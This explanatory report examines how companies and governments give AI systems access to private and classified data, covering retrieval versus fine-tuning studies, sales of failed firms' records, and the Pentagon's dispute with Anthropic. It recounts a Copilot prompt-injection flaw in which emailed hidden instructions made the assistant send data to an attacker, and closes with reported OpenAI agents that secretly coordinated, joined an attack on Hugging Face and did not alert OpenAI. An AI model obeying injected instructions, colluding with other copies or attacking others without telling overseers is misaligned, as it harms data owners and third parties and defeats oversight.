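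The vendor of the software that stores a company's data can also refuse access. *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* (McLaughlin and Palazzolo) reports that Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, blocked other software firms from searching or storing Slack messages, even with customers' permission. Such restrictions can prevent a company from using the AI system of its choice to search its own messages.

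An AI agent may use an employee's login or have its own account. With a separate account, an administrator can limit the agent to certain files, such as the invoices folder, and can see in the logs what it opened. But an agent that works for hours reads far more than a person would, and some of what it reads may come from outsiders. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, the instructions could make it send internal data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

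AI software remembers information between sessions by saving text and putting it back into the context later. A coding agent may keep a file of notes in a project's folder, listing which tests to run and which mistakes to avoid. Everyone on the project can read and correct the file, and deleting a wrong note is easier than removing information from a model's weights.

The weights of a fine-tuned model have no access controls. If a company fine-tunes a model on its personnel files and lets all staff use it, the model might reveal a salary to anyone who asks the right question. A retrieval system could block searches of those files by anyone outside the personnel department. Deleting a file after fine-tuning also doesn't remove its contents from the model. A company therefore has good reason to fine-tune only on material that every user is allowed to see, and to leave out prices and other facts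 that change often.

### What providers may do with business data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise in their business contracts not to train on customers' data by default. OpenAI's services agreement bars it from using customers' content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on customers' content, although it may use conversations that a customer sends as feedback or shares through an opt-in program. Google Cloud's terms require a customer's permission or instruction before Google trains or fine-tunes a model on that customer's data. These terms are stricter than the usual defaults for consumer chats.

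A company's files don't normally help its competitors through a shared model. Two airlines may each connect the same Claude model to their own booking data, and neither airline's data changes the model's weights. When a company pays a provider to fine-tune a model, the provider reserves the resulting version for that company.

A provider that is barred from training on a customer's data may still store it. OpenAI has normally kept text that passes through its programming interface for up to 30 days to check for abuse. In May 2025, a federal court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted. Until that September, the order applied to many smaller businesses without their consent. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing.

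### Files that staff could open but never found

An assistant that respects every permission can still expose secrets if the permissions are too broad. According to Microsoft's documentation, 365 Copilot shows people only material they already have permission to view. But in many companies, people can view far more than anyone intended. A manager who wants to share one spreadsheet with a colleague may open the whole folder to everyone and then forget about it. If someone saves a list of planned layoffs there years later, Copilot could show it to any employee.

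Before AI assistants, such files were fairly safe because few people knew they existed. An employee would have had to guess the right folder or search for the right words, and most had no reason to try. An assistant can find the relevant file when someone asks "What changes are planned for my team?", even if that person doesn't know the file exists. In November 2024 Business Insider quoted a Microsoft employee who said that ordinary staff at some customer companies could suddenly see their chief executive's emails through Copilot.

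The assistant can also combine information from different files. A travel booking, a calendar entry for a meeting with a law firm and a new folder with a code name might each mean little alone, but together they could reveal that the company is about to buy a competitor. Checking the permissions on each file separately would not prevent this.

Companies can correct the permissions, label sensitive files so that the assistant ignores them, or limit the assistant's search to a list of approved sites. Microsoft offers the last option as a temporary measure while customers review their settings. Limiting the search makes the assistant less useful, because much of what employees want to find is in places nobody has reviewed. Poor permissions could also create a legal problem, since a judge might doubt that a company took reasonable steps to protect a trade secret that all 5,000 employees could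 open.

### Supplying the missing data

The tests on Atlassian's acronyms and on startups' code measured how badly models do when they haven't been trained on a company's material. Newer experiments give models such material and measure how much it helps.

In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied code libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that programmers use in their own software. Many companies have private libraries, but the researchers couldn't easily test these. They instead used two public libraries released in 2024, ndonnx and numba-cuda, and picked models that were unlikely to have trained on them. The models had to write programs for 169 tasks with ndonnx and 187 with numba-cuda.

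In one condition, a model received only the task. In another, it also received a description of every function it needed, which is more than a real search tool would reliably find. In a third, each model first used the library's documentation to invent and solve small practice tasks, then combined them into harder ones. Software removed solutions that failed to run or failed their tests, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the resulting 6,000 or 20,000 examples. The table shows how often a single attempt passed all the tests.

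| Model and library | Task only | With documentation | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, ndonnx | 20% | 38% | 48% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, ndonnx | 23% | 53% | 48% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ndonnx | 16% | 30% | 32% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, numba-cuda | 11% | 18% | 24% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, numba-cuda | 16% | 25% | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, numba-cuda | 8% | 13% | 24% | 28% |

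The documentation helped in every case, but most tasks remained unsolved in all except one. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, also improved only from 36% to 44% on numba-cuda. The models often used a function wrongly even when given the right description of it. One model gave a single input to a function that needed three.

Fine-tuning worked better than providing the documentation in five of the six cases, even though the models had written the practice material from that same documentation and received no other documents about the library. The gain must have come from practice and running the programs, which reveals errors that a description of a function may not mention. So some of what a model lacks is closer to know-how than to a missing document.

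Real retrieval did much worse than ideal retrieval. The three search methods tested found only 4% to 23% of the functions a task needed. Irrelevant results also lowered performance. When Qwen had to solve ordinary programming problems with numba-cuda documentation always in its context, its success rate fell from 85% to between 53% and 59%. The fine-tuned Qwen scored 84% on the same problems. A company that connects its assistant to all its data may therefore make it worse at work that doesn't need that data.

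These models are all small or fairly old, partly because newer ones might already have been trained on the libraries. Stronger models would probably make better use of documentation, but there is some evidence that the problem remains as models improve. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on larger models in *Learning from Execution*, and none passed 60% even with all the documentation they needed.

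Li and colleagues then tested a memory system that runs each program the model writes and records what happened in notes stored outside the model's weights. Some notes concern one function ("convert the input first"), others concern functions that work together, and others hold past tasks with the code that solved them. The system adds the relevant notes to the context for the next task. This raised the success rate by an average of 18.4 percentage points compared with retrieval alone. With one of the search methods, the success rate of GLM-4-Plus, a large model, rose from 33% to 69% on ndonnx.

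The notes on past tasks helped the smallest models a great deal. Without them, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 46% to 16% on numba-cuda. A real company might gain less, because tasks written for a single benchmark probably resemble one another more than a programmer's tasks over a month. The method also depends on running a program to test whether it works, which a company can't do with a marketing plan.

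In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) at IBM used real private code from two products, a database system with 13 million lines of code and an asset management platform with 1.3 million. They fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights on hundreds of thousands of examples cut from each product's code. The models had to complete code that a programmer had started, such as the inputs to a function. The researchers scored each suggestion by the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the right code, so a lower score is better.

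By this measure, fine-tuning did far better. For function calls in the database system, suggestions from IBM's Granite model needed an average of 9,834 edits before fine-tuning, 9,560 with retrieval and 45 after fine-tuning. Most of that difference is misleading, because the untuned model kept writing long after it had finished the call, and all the extra text counted as errors. Finkler and colleagues therefore also scored only the best opening part of each suggestion. The figures were then 84, 82 and 42, which is still a clear gain.

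Fine-tuning helped most with function calls and with logging, the code that records what a program is doing. Both follow conventions that appear thousands of times in a company's code. It helped less, or not at all, with the contents of loops and conditions, which depend on what the program is for. On the second measure, Granite did slightly to moderately worse after fine-tuning in five of the 12 combinations of product and code type. Programmers who tried the fine-tuned version in their normal work still preferred it, because its suggestions were short and easy to correct.

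These results seem to contradict the experiment by Rakotonirina and colleagues, where putting a document in the context worked better than fine-tuning, but the models had to learn different things. To report last quarter's revenue, a model only has to copy one number from its context. The way a company's programmers write log messages is a habit spread over 13 million lines, and no short passage contains it. So companies probably do best to retrieve facts and to teach conventions through fine-tuning or accumulated notes.

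### A small model that beat much larger ones

The largest gain comes from FORM, a public programming language that few people use. The physicist Jos Vermaseren created it in 1984 for the very long formulas of particle physics. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) found that without documentation, none of the models he tried, including one with 756 billion weights, wrote a working program for any of 100 tasks. He infers that their training data contained almost no FORM code, although the manual is public.

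Chargeishvili had a large model write about 10,000 FORM programs from instructions and ran each one in FORM. He discarded those that failed or gave trivial results, and had a second large model check that the rest followed the instructions. Adding programs from a tutorial and questions about the language brought the total to 4,633 training examples. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

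The small model solved 97.7% of 664 tasks with known answers. GLM-5.2, which has 756 billion weights, solved 75.5%, even though it received part of a guide to FORM's syntax and the small model did not. The small model lost at most 2.6 percentage points on tests of general ability.

The 22-point lead is partly a product of the test. Software apparently generated those 664 tasks much as it generated many of the training examples, so the small model had practiced on very similar problems. Without that advantage, it solved six of 41 tasks from the tutorial, while GLM-5.2 solved nine, and 11 of 22 harder tasks, while the best large model solved 13. Neither difference is statistically significant. The large models also had only one attempt at each task. A programmer using one as an agent would let it run its code, read the error messages and try again, which might close much of the 22-point gap.

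Still, a physicist with one graphics processor produced a model that matched or beat systems almost a hundred times its size in this narrow field. A company with an in-house programming language could do the same if it has software to check the examples.

### BloombergGPT

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg presented BloombergGPT, which at the time looked like the best demonstration of what a company could do with its own archive. Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text collected over four decades and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model clearly beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

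BloombergGPT's lead didn't last, because OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later that year, researchers from Queen's University in Canada and the bank JPMorgan compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from companies' financial reports, BloombergGPT scored 43%, while GPT-4 scored about 76% without being given any examples. GPT-4 was also much better at judging whether financial news was good or bad. BloombergGPT stayed slightly ahead at picking out the names of people, places and organizations.

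BloombergGPT is weaker evidence that private data matters little compared with scale than people suggest when they cite it as proof, because most of its financial text wasn't private. About 298 billion of the 363 billion financial tokens came from web pages. Only 5 billion came from articles and other material that Bloomberg had written, less than 1% of everything the model trained on. The tests also used public documents, such as news and company reports, and none of the questions were about something that only Bloomberg knew.

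BloombergGPT shows that a stronger model can learn to read financial text without a specialist corpus. Models also get better at this with each generation, so a company that spends a year building its own may find a better one on sale before it finishes. But even a larger corpus of public text won't contain a library that only the company uses.

### Buying the records of failed companies

AI developers also want private company records, mainly to train agents to do office work. Public text contains plenty of advice on handling a customer's complaint but few complete records of someone doing it. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news item, describes an employee who can't log in to a website. The support ticket records the problem, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email gives the solution and the code archive contains the change. Together, these records give an agent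 a worked example. Data companies also use such records to build simulated workplaces where agents practice tasks and get a score. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on these training environments, according to TechSpot.

Failed startups are a convenient source because their records are often all they have left to sell. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, opened a marketplace for code and workplace data in April 2026 and had handled more than 150 deals by October, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder of a crypto startup received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its documents and chats. Protege, which helps companies sell their data, has handled at least $100 million of deals so far in 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Some owners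 refuse to sell. The founder of a startup called Warmly turned down an offer of up to $300,000 for its chats, code, files and meeting transcripts from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI laboratories. Mercor made the offer eight days after Warmly announced that it was being acquired.

The largest known sale of internal company data involved Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal records with a bid of $10 million, beating Mercor's $7.5 million (Fortune, 2026). The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, as well as spreadsheets, calendars and software code. Google plans to use them to improve its AI models, according to *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026).

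That is less than two cents per message. If Spirit's emails average 50 words and its chat messages six, the figures Educating Silicon used for the world's mail, they contain about 8 billion words, only 0.2% as much text as Olmo 3's final mixture. Google evidently wanted the records for what they show about office work. Nick Heiner, who leads this work at the data company Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's chats, email and calendars combined, if its conversations have enough variety and depth. No company has published tests comparing training on such records with the alternatives, so the buyers may be overpaying.

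The flight attendants' union objected to the sale. It argued that the deal protected customers' data better than employees' data, although most of the sensitive material was about employees, according to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*. Google replied that it would receive no personal information. The sale also drew criticism from 121 members of Congress.

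*Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) describes the stricter terms that Google then accepted. Google agreed not to receive employees' medical data, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary and safety records, or identity documents. It also promised not to try to identify anyone, and accepted an independent assessor, chosen together with the union, to check that personal details had been removed. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17.

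The promise not to identify anyone matters because removing names may not be enough to keep people anonymous, as it wasn't for the forum users whom Lermen and colleagues' agent identified. An airline's chats are full of routes, dates and job titles, which would similarly narrow down who wrote a message.

The value of the sale to Google is in learning how thousands of people did their jobs, a skill that AI agents could then use at any company. The records probably contain few facts that would help Google compete. The airline no longer flies, so it has no plans left to discover, and Google didn't need its fares anyway, though the records may still show what terms airports and aircraft lessors were willing to accept.

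### Work samples from contractors

OpenAI has sought similar material from individuals. With the training-data firm Handshake AI, it asked contractors to upload real files from their past and current jobs, including documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code, along with the request that led to each one. *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, an Outlook Business article relaying a Wired report, says OpenAI gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to remove confidential and personal details.

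Lawyers objected that OpenAI was relying on the contractors to decide what was confidential, according to Storyboard18. A consultant who deletes the client's name from a presentation may leave in a confidential cost figure. The contractor often doesn't own the file, since employers normally own the work their employees do for them. Under US law, a company can be liable for acquiring a trade secret if it had reason to know that the person supplying it was breaking a duty of confidentiality. OpenAI could point to its instructions and its tool as evidence that it tried to avoid this. It declined to comment to Wired.

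Contractors' files are more likely than the records from the Spirit sale to contain secrets that still matter. Spirit's records date from before it closed, but a contractor's file may describe a product that a current employer plans to launch next year. The employer would have no way of knowing that OpenAI had the file.

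## How governments give AI systems access to classified data

To use AI with classified documents, governments run a copy of a company's model on a closed network that only people with a clearance can use. An employer may never learn that one of its files has reached an AI company, and governments can't accept that risk with classified documents.

A model on a classified network can read classified documents in its context and keep nothing afterwards. Engineers can also train it on the documents, so that some of their content enters its weights. Until at least March 2026, language models on American classified networks read classified documents but were not trained on them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Secrecy depends on controlling who sees each document, and a model's weights have no such controls.

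### Reading classified files without keeping them

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who covers Iraq and asks an AI assistant how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. Software searches a library of classified reports that she is cleared to read and passes the relevant passages to a commercial model, such as Google's Gemini, on a secure server. The model uses those passages to write an answer. Administrators often set these systems to delete the question and answer when the session ends, and the model's weights do not change.

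This is the same kind of retrieval that companies use, with stricter control over the library. If the analyst asks for the names of American informants in China, the search finds nothing, because her library has no reports on China and the model never trained on any. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each open only to people who need it for their work. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, runs Unstructured, a company that converts government files into a searchable form. He told German that compartments would go "out the window" if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets.

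Suppose an agency has ten compartments and its staff have access to different combinations of them. With retrieval, the agency needs ten libraries and a list of who may open each. If it trained models on the files, it would need a separate model for every combination that someone holds, up to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 models. Nobody would hold most of these combinations, but even 50 models would be expensive to train and keep current. The agency could instead train a small add-on for each compartment and combine them for each user, but combining add-ons worked poorly in the experiment by Rakotonirina and colleagues.

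Retrieval also helps an analyst mark her own documents correctly, because the software can list the passages it supplied and their markings. An answer drawn from a trained model's weights comes with no record of which documents contributed to it, so she couldn't tell whether it contained a Secret fact, a public one or a made-up one.

Compilation remains a risk even if the model only reads, because it might combine 20 Secret reports into a conclusion that should be Top Secret.

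### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

The Pentagon started using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic got Claude onto classified networks through a 2024 deal in which the data analysis company Palantir supplied the secure software and Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud servers. The Pentagon had approved very few other language models for these networks by early 2026, German reports.

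In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence. Drawing on more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the department's classified networks. By February 2026, officials were pressing AI companies to offer their models at every classification level and with fewer restrictions on use, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*.

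The US military reportedly used Claude to help capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and then in its attack on Iran, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products before the Iran attack. The Decoder reports that models in classified environments analyzed targets in Iran.

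Analyzing targets requires current secret information, so these reports are good evidence that models have been reading valuable classified material. They are weak evidence of how much the models helped, since the models may have summarized long documents, which staff could have done more slowly, or found targets that staff would have missed. In July, Senator Warren's office (2026) criticized the department in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* for not telling Congress and the public how it uses these tools.

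### The dispute over contract limits

A government controls its own files, but the company that supplies an AI model can set conditions on how the model is used. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on those conditions. The dates below come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court opinion, and from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

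| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth publicly calls for the company's designation as a supply-chain risk |
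| March 3 | Hegseth makes the designation formal |
| March 6 | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in Washington and San Francisco |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation |
| August | A judge in San Francisco strikes down a parallel designation |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
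| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted no contractual limits beyond those already in law. A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts because its products might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage.

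The appeals court majority found the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

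Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had reached the opposite result a month earlier under a different law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim." Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

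As of November 20, the appeals court in Washington had not decided whether to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials has urged the full court to reconsider, warning that the ruling threatens all defense contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

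On a closed network, Katsas's worry about sudden shutdowns applies more to a model refusing requests than to its developer switching it off, because the developer normally has no connection through which to do so. The model may refuse a request because its developer trained it to refuse requests of that kind, and it may do so in a case nobody anticipated, which would make its access to the files useless.

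The Pentagon raised the same problem with OpenAI. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated version of OpenAI's contract calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI's spokesman said that the department had proposed the wording in a draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI objected. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the statement within hours. It is unclear whether the clause took effect, but OpenAI has confirmed that the Pentagon asked for it.

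### Replacing one model with several

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use." The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department initially named seven companies and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

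The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, two of the Pentagon's security grades for cloud systems. Level 6 covers information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is generally understood to cover more sensitive systems. The list includes both model developers and companies that mainly provide computing. A model still needs a secure place to run, as Claude did in 2024.

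Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the move away from Anthropic was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the work on Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and choosing targets, had moved months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had already missed its own 180-day deadline, which fell on September 2. Michael speaks for one side of the dispute, and the department hasn't published how it calculated the 90%.

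Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. The Pentagon has not published a comparison, and its users may have been comparing new models with an older version of Claude. Michael said the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model, because the leading company changes so often.

The Pentagon's switch away from Claude was probably easier because Claude had read the classified files but had not been trained on them. The files stayed on the Pentagon's own systems, where software could pass them to another company's model. If engineers had trained Claude on them, the department would have lost what Claude had learned and had to repeat the training for each replacement. It still had to adapt the software around the model, which may be why removing one supplier took more than six months.

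### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing an American defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Earlier contracts had allowed training only for older computer vision models, which recognize objects in images, and on commercially available data.

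Under the conditions The Decoder describes, the companies would train a copy of a model in a data center that the government had accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any classified material, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

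The promised benefit of training on classified data is more accurate and detailed answers. Engadget suggests that a trained model could draw on past situations that are not public. It could also learn skills that are hard to convey in a few pages of context. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with code libraries, practice usually helped models more than documentation did. Intelligence work may involve similar skills, such as telling a radar image of a hidden missile launcher from one of a parked truck. Engineers can train a model on ten thousand labeled images, too many for an analyst to paste into a question.

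Current secrets are less suited to training, because a model that has memorized the enemy's positions from last spring may repeat them as if they were up to date. Retrieval would give the model this week's assessment.

The plan's main danger is that the model could reveal secrets within the government. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the data would probably not become public, because only the military would use these versions. But if the whole department shared one model, it could give staff information they were not cleared to see. For example, a supply officer who asked which ports were safe might get an answer based on an informant's report, with enough detail to identify the informant.

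Developers could train the model to refuse questions about material the user isn't cleared to see, but similar safeguards have failed on commercial models. The department could train only on material that every user is allowed to see, which would leave out much of the most valuable information. It could also give each group its own model, at much greater cost. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this a catch-22, because a model needs enough data to do its job, but that data would include information some users shouldn't have.

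The Pentagon has not announced that any training on classified data has begun. Vincent describes the models on the department's unclassified platform as "government-tuned," but tuning a model for unclassified work doesn't require classified data. A training run that used such data might itself be classified, so the lack of an announcement is only modest evidence that none has taken place.

### GenAI.mil and the limits of access

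Most American military staff use AI on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that the Pentagon launched in December 2025. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). That figure counts everyone who has used it, even someone who logged in once after Hegseth told the entire department to do so. The department says GenAI.mil has cut many tasks from months to days, but it gave no data on how many.

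The Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal first offered Gemini, then added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT was added only after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). If each new version has to wait as long, military users will get models whose knowledge is several months more out of date than it was at public release. Retrieval can supply newer facts, but it can't give an older model the abilities of a newer one.

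In September an official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API, the interface that lets other software use a model, so the official couldn't build agents on it or use it inside an email inbox. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. This is one person's estimate, and it probably reflects the tasks that suit AI best.

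Other staff may have had more freedom. A Navy photograph from July 2026 shows the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents. The tools may have reached some units before others, or the sailors may have been learning to build something simpler than the official had in mind. Another official refused to look at any work that staff had not put through AI at least once.

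The restrictions have drawbacks, but they give some protection. An assistant with access to an inbox reads messages from outsiders, and an attacker could exploit the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot by hiding instructions in such a message. An agent with a military account could do more damage than one that only answers questions.

GenAI.mil's limits don't apply to every government system. Ask Sage, a commercial platform with subscriptions from 14,000 teams across 27 agencies, lets users ask approved models about their own restricted files. German reported in April that GenAI.mil could not search secure databases of Top Secret files, although a Pentagon official told him the department wanted AI tools at all classification levels. An officer's access to AI for classified work depends on the network and on what their unit has bought. The number of GenAI.mil users, 1.3 million, is therefore a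 poor measure of that access.

### NATO and China

In March 2025, NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven for its operational command to combine intelligence and select targets, among other uses. That November, it ordered Google cloud software that runs without an internet connection for an analysis and training center in Poland.

NATO has an even stronger reason than the Pentagon to let models read classified documents without training on them, because its members own much of the intelligence and don't share all of it with one another. A retrieval system can keep each country's restrictions attached to its documents, whereas a single model trained on everything would mix the documents together. A country that later withdrew a report could not easily remove what the model had learned from it.

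*OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help during an exercise in November 2026. An exercise can use invented data, so this is evidence that NATO wants agents, but not that those agents have access to its live classified files.

ChatBIT, a Chinese chatbot for military use, is an example of the training route. Researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described it in 2024. They had fine-tuned Meta's freely downloadable Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. That is a small amount of data, and the Llama model was weak even for 2024. It isn't publicly known whether any of the records were classified or whether the army put ChatBIT into service.

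Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop people who already had the weights. A government that downloads a model can run it on a closed network and train it on any files it likes, without negotiating with the developer. The model will be somewhat weaker, but by Raschka's measure the lag is only about three months, less time than the Pentagon spent removing Claude.

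## Whether access to private information adds up to a decisive advantage

Companies and governments already let AI systems read many of their secrets, but this doesn't put any AI system close to a decisive strategic advantage. If ten thousand firms each let a model read their files, each firm's assistant can read only that firm's files, and no one has access to all of them.

Private information could give someone a lead over all rivals combined only if they held current secrets from many organizations in one place and used them before the owners reacted.

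### How many organizations

For business, the case that one party could reach into many organizations is strong. A few companies supply the most capable models, and competitors often use the same one. Even a model withheld from the public spread quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, but more than 40 companies and organizations were testing it with Anthropic's permission, and its users included the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An unfixed flaw is one of the most useful secrets an organization has, because exploiting it can expose the others.

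However, the organizations with the most important secrets are the least likely to use the same AI provider. The Chinese army won't connect its files to an American company's servers. The Pentagon has spread its classified work over eight companies, on networks that normally send nothing back to the developers. An AI provider might therefore learn a great deal about American retailers and nothing about the Chinese navy. That knowledge could make the provider very powerful in some markets, but it would not let the provider prevail over a rival state.

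### Copies that share weights but not what they read

Suppose a bank splits its door code into two numbers, keeps one and gives the other to a security firm that uses the same AI model. Each copy of the model can read only its own firm's number, so neither can work out the code. The copies have the same weights, but what each one reads stays in its own context, so adding thousands more copies at other firms doesn't help.

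Copies of a model with identical weights tend to make similar decisions when they have similar information. Assistants advising two competing sellers might therefore both recommend a high price, even though they never communicate and neither learns the other seller's costs.

The table lists what could join up the copies' reading, and who would gain.

| What joins the copies | What it would pool | Who gains first |
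|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' data | Skills, and facts that many documents repeat | The provider, then every customer of the new model |
| Memory shared between customers | Notes and records from each customer's work | The customers who share it, and the provider |
| Copies exchanging messages | Whatever each copy passes on | Whoever set the task, or the AI system if it has aims of its own |
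| The provider's own logs | The full text of requests and answers | The provider, or anyone who seizes or steals the logs |

Training is a poor way to pool secrets. By default, the leading providers don't train on business customers' data, and a model usually retains little of a fact that appears only once in its training data. If a new model did learn a secret, every customer could ask about it, including rivals, so a provider would gain a lead only if it kept the model to itself.

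Shared memory is normally limited to one customer's account. RealPage, the largest supplier of software that recommends rents to American landlords, shows what can happen without that limit. According to the US Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), its software collected unpublished data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used it to recommend prices to all of them. The landlords shared the data willingly because they expected to gain. The department alleged that renters paid for it, and that RealPage had unlawfully monopolized the market for such software or tried to. So the owners of secrets may not object to pooling them if someone else bears the cost. But RealPage's data covered one industry, and the advantage stayed within it.

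Copies can also start pooling information without anyone planning it. OpenAI meant tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very difficult cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 found one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that a handful considered alerting OpenAI, but found none that did.

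These agents were all working for one company on the same test. Copies in separate firms have different tasks and would need a way to communicate between firms, which administrators can block or at least monitor. The episode is still good evidence that a company can't rely on one copy to report what the others are doing.

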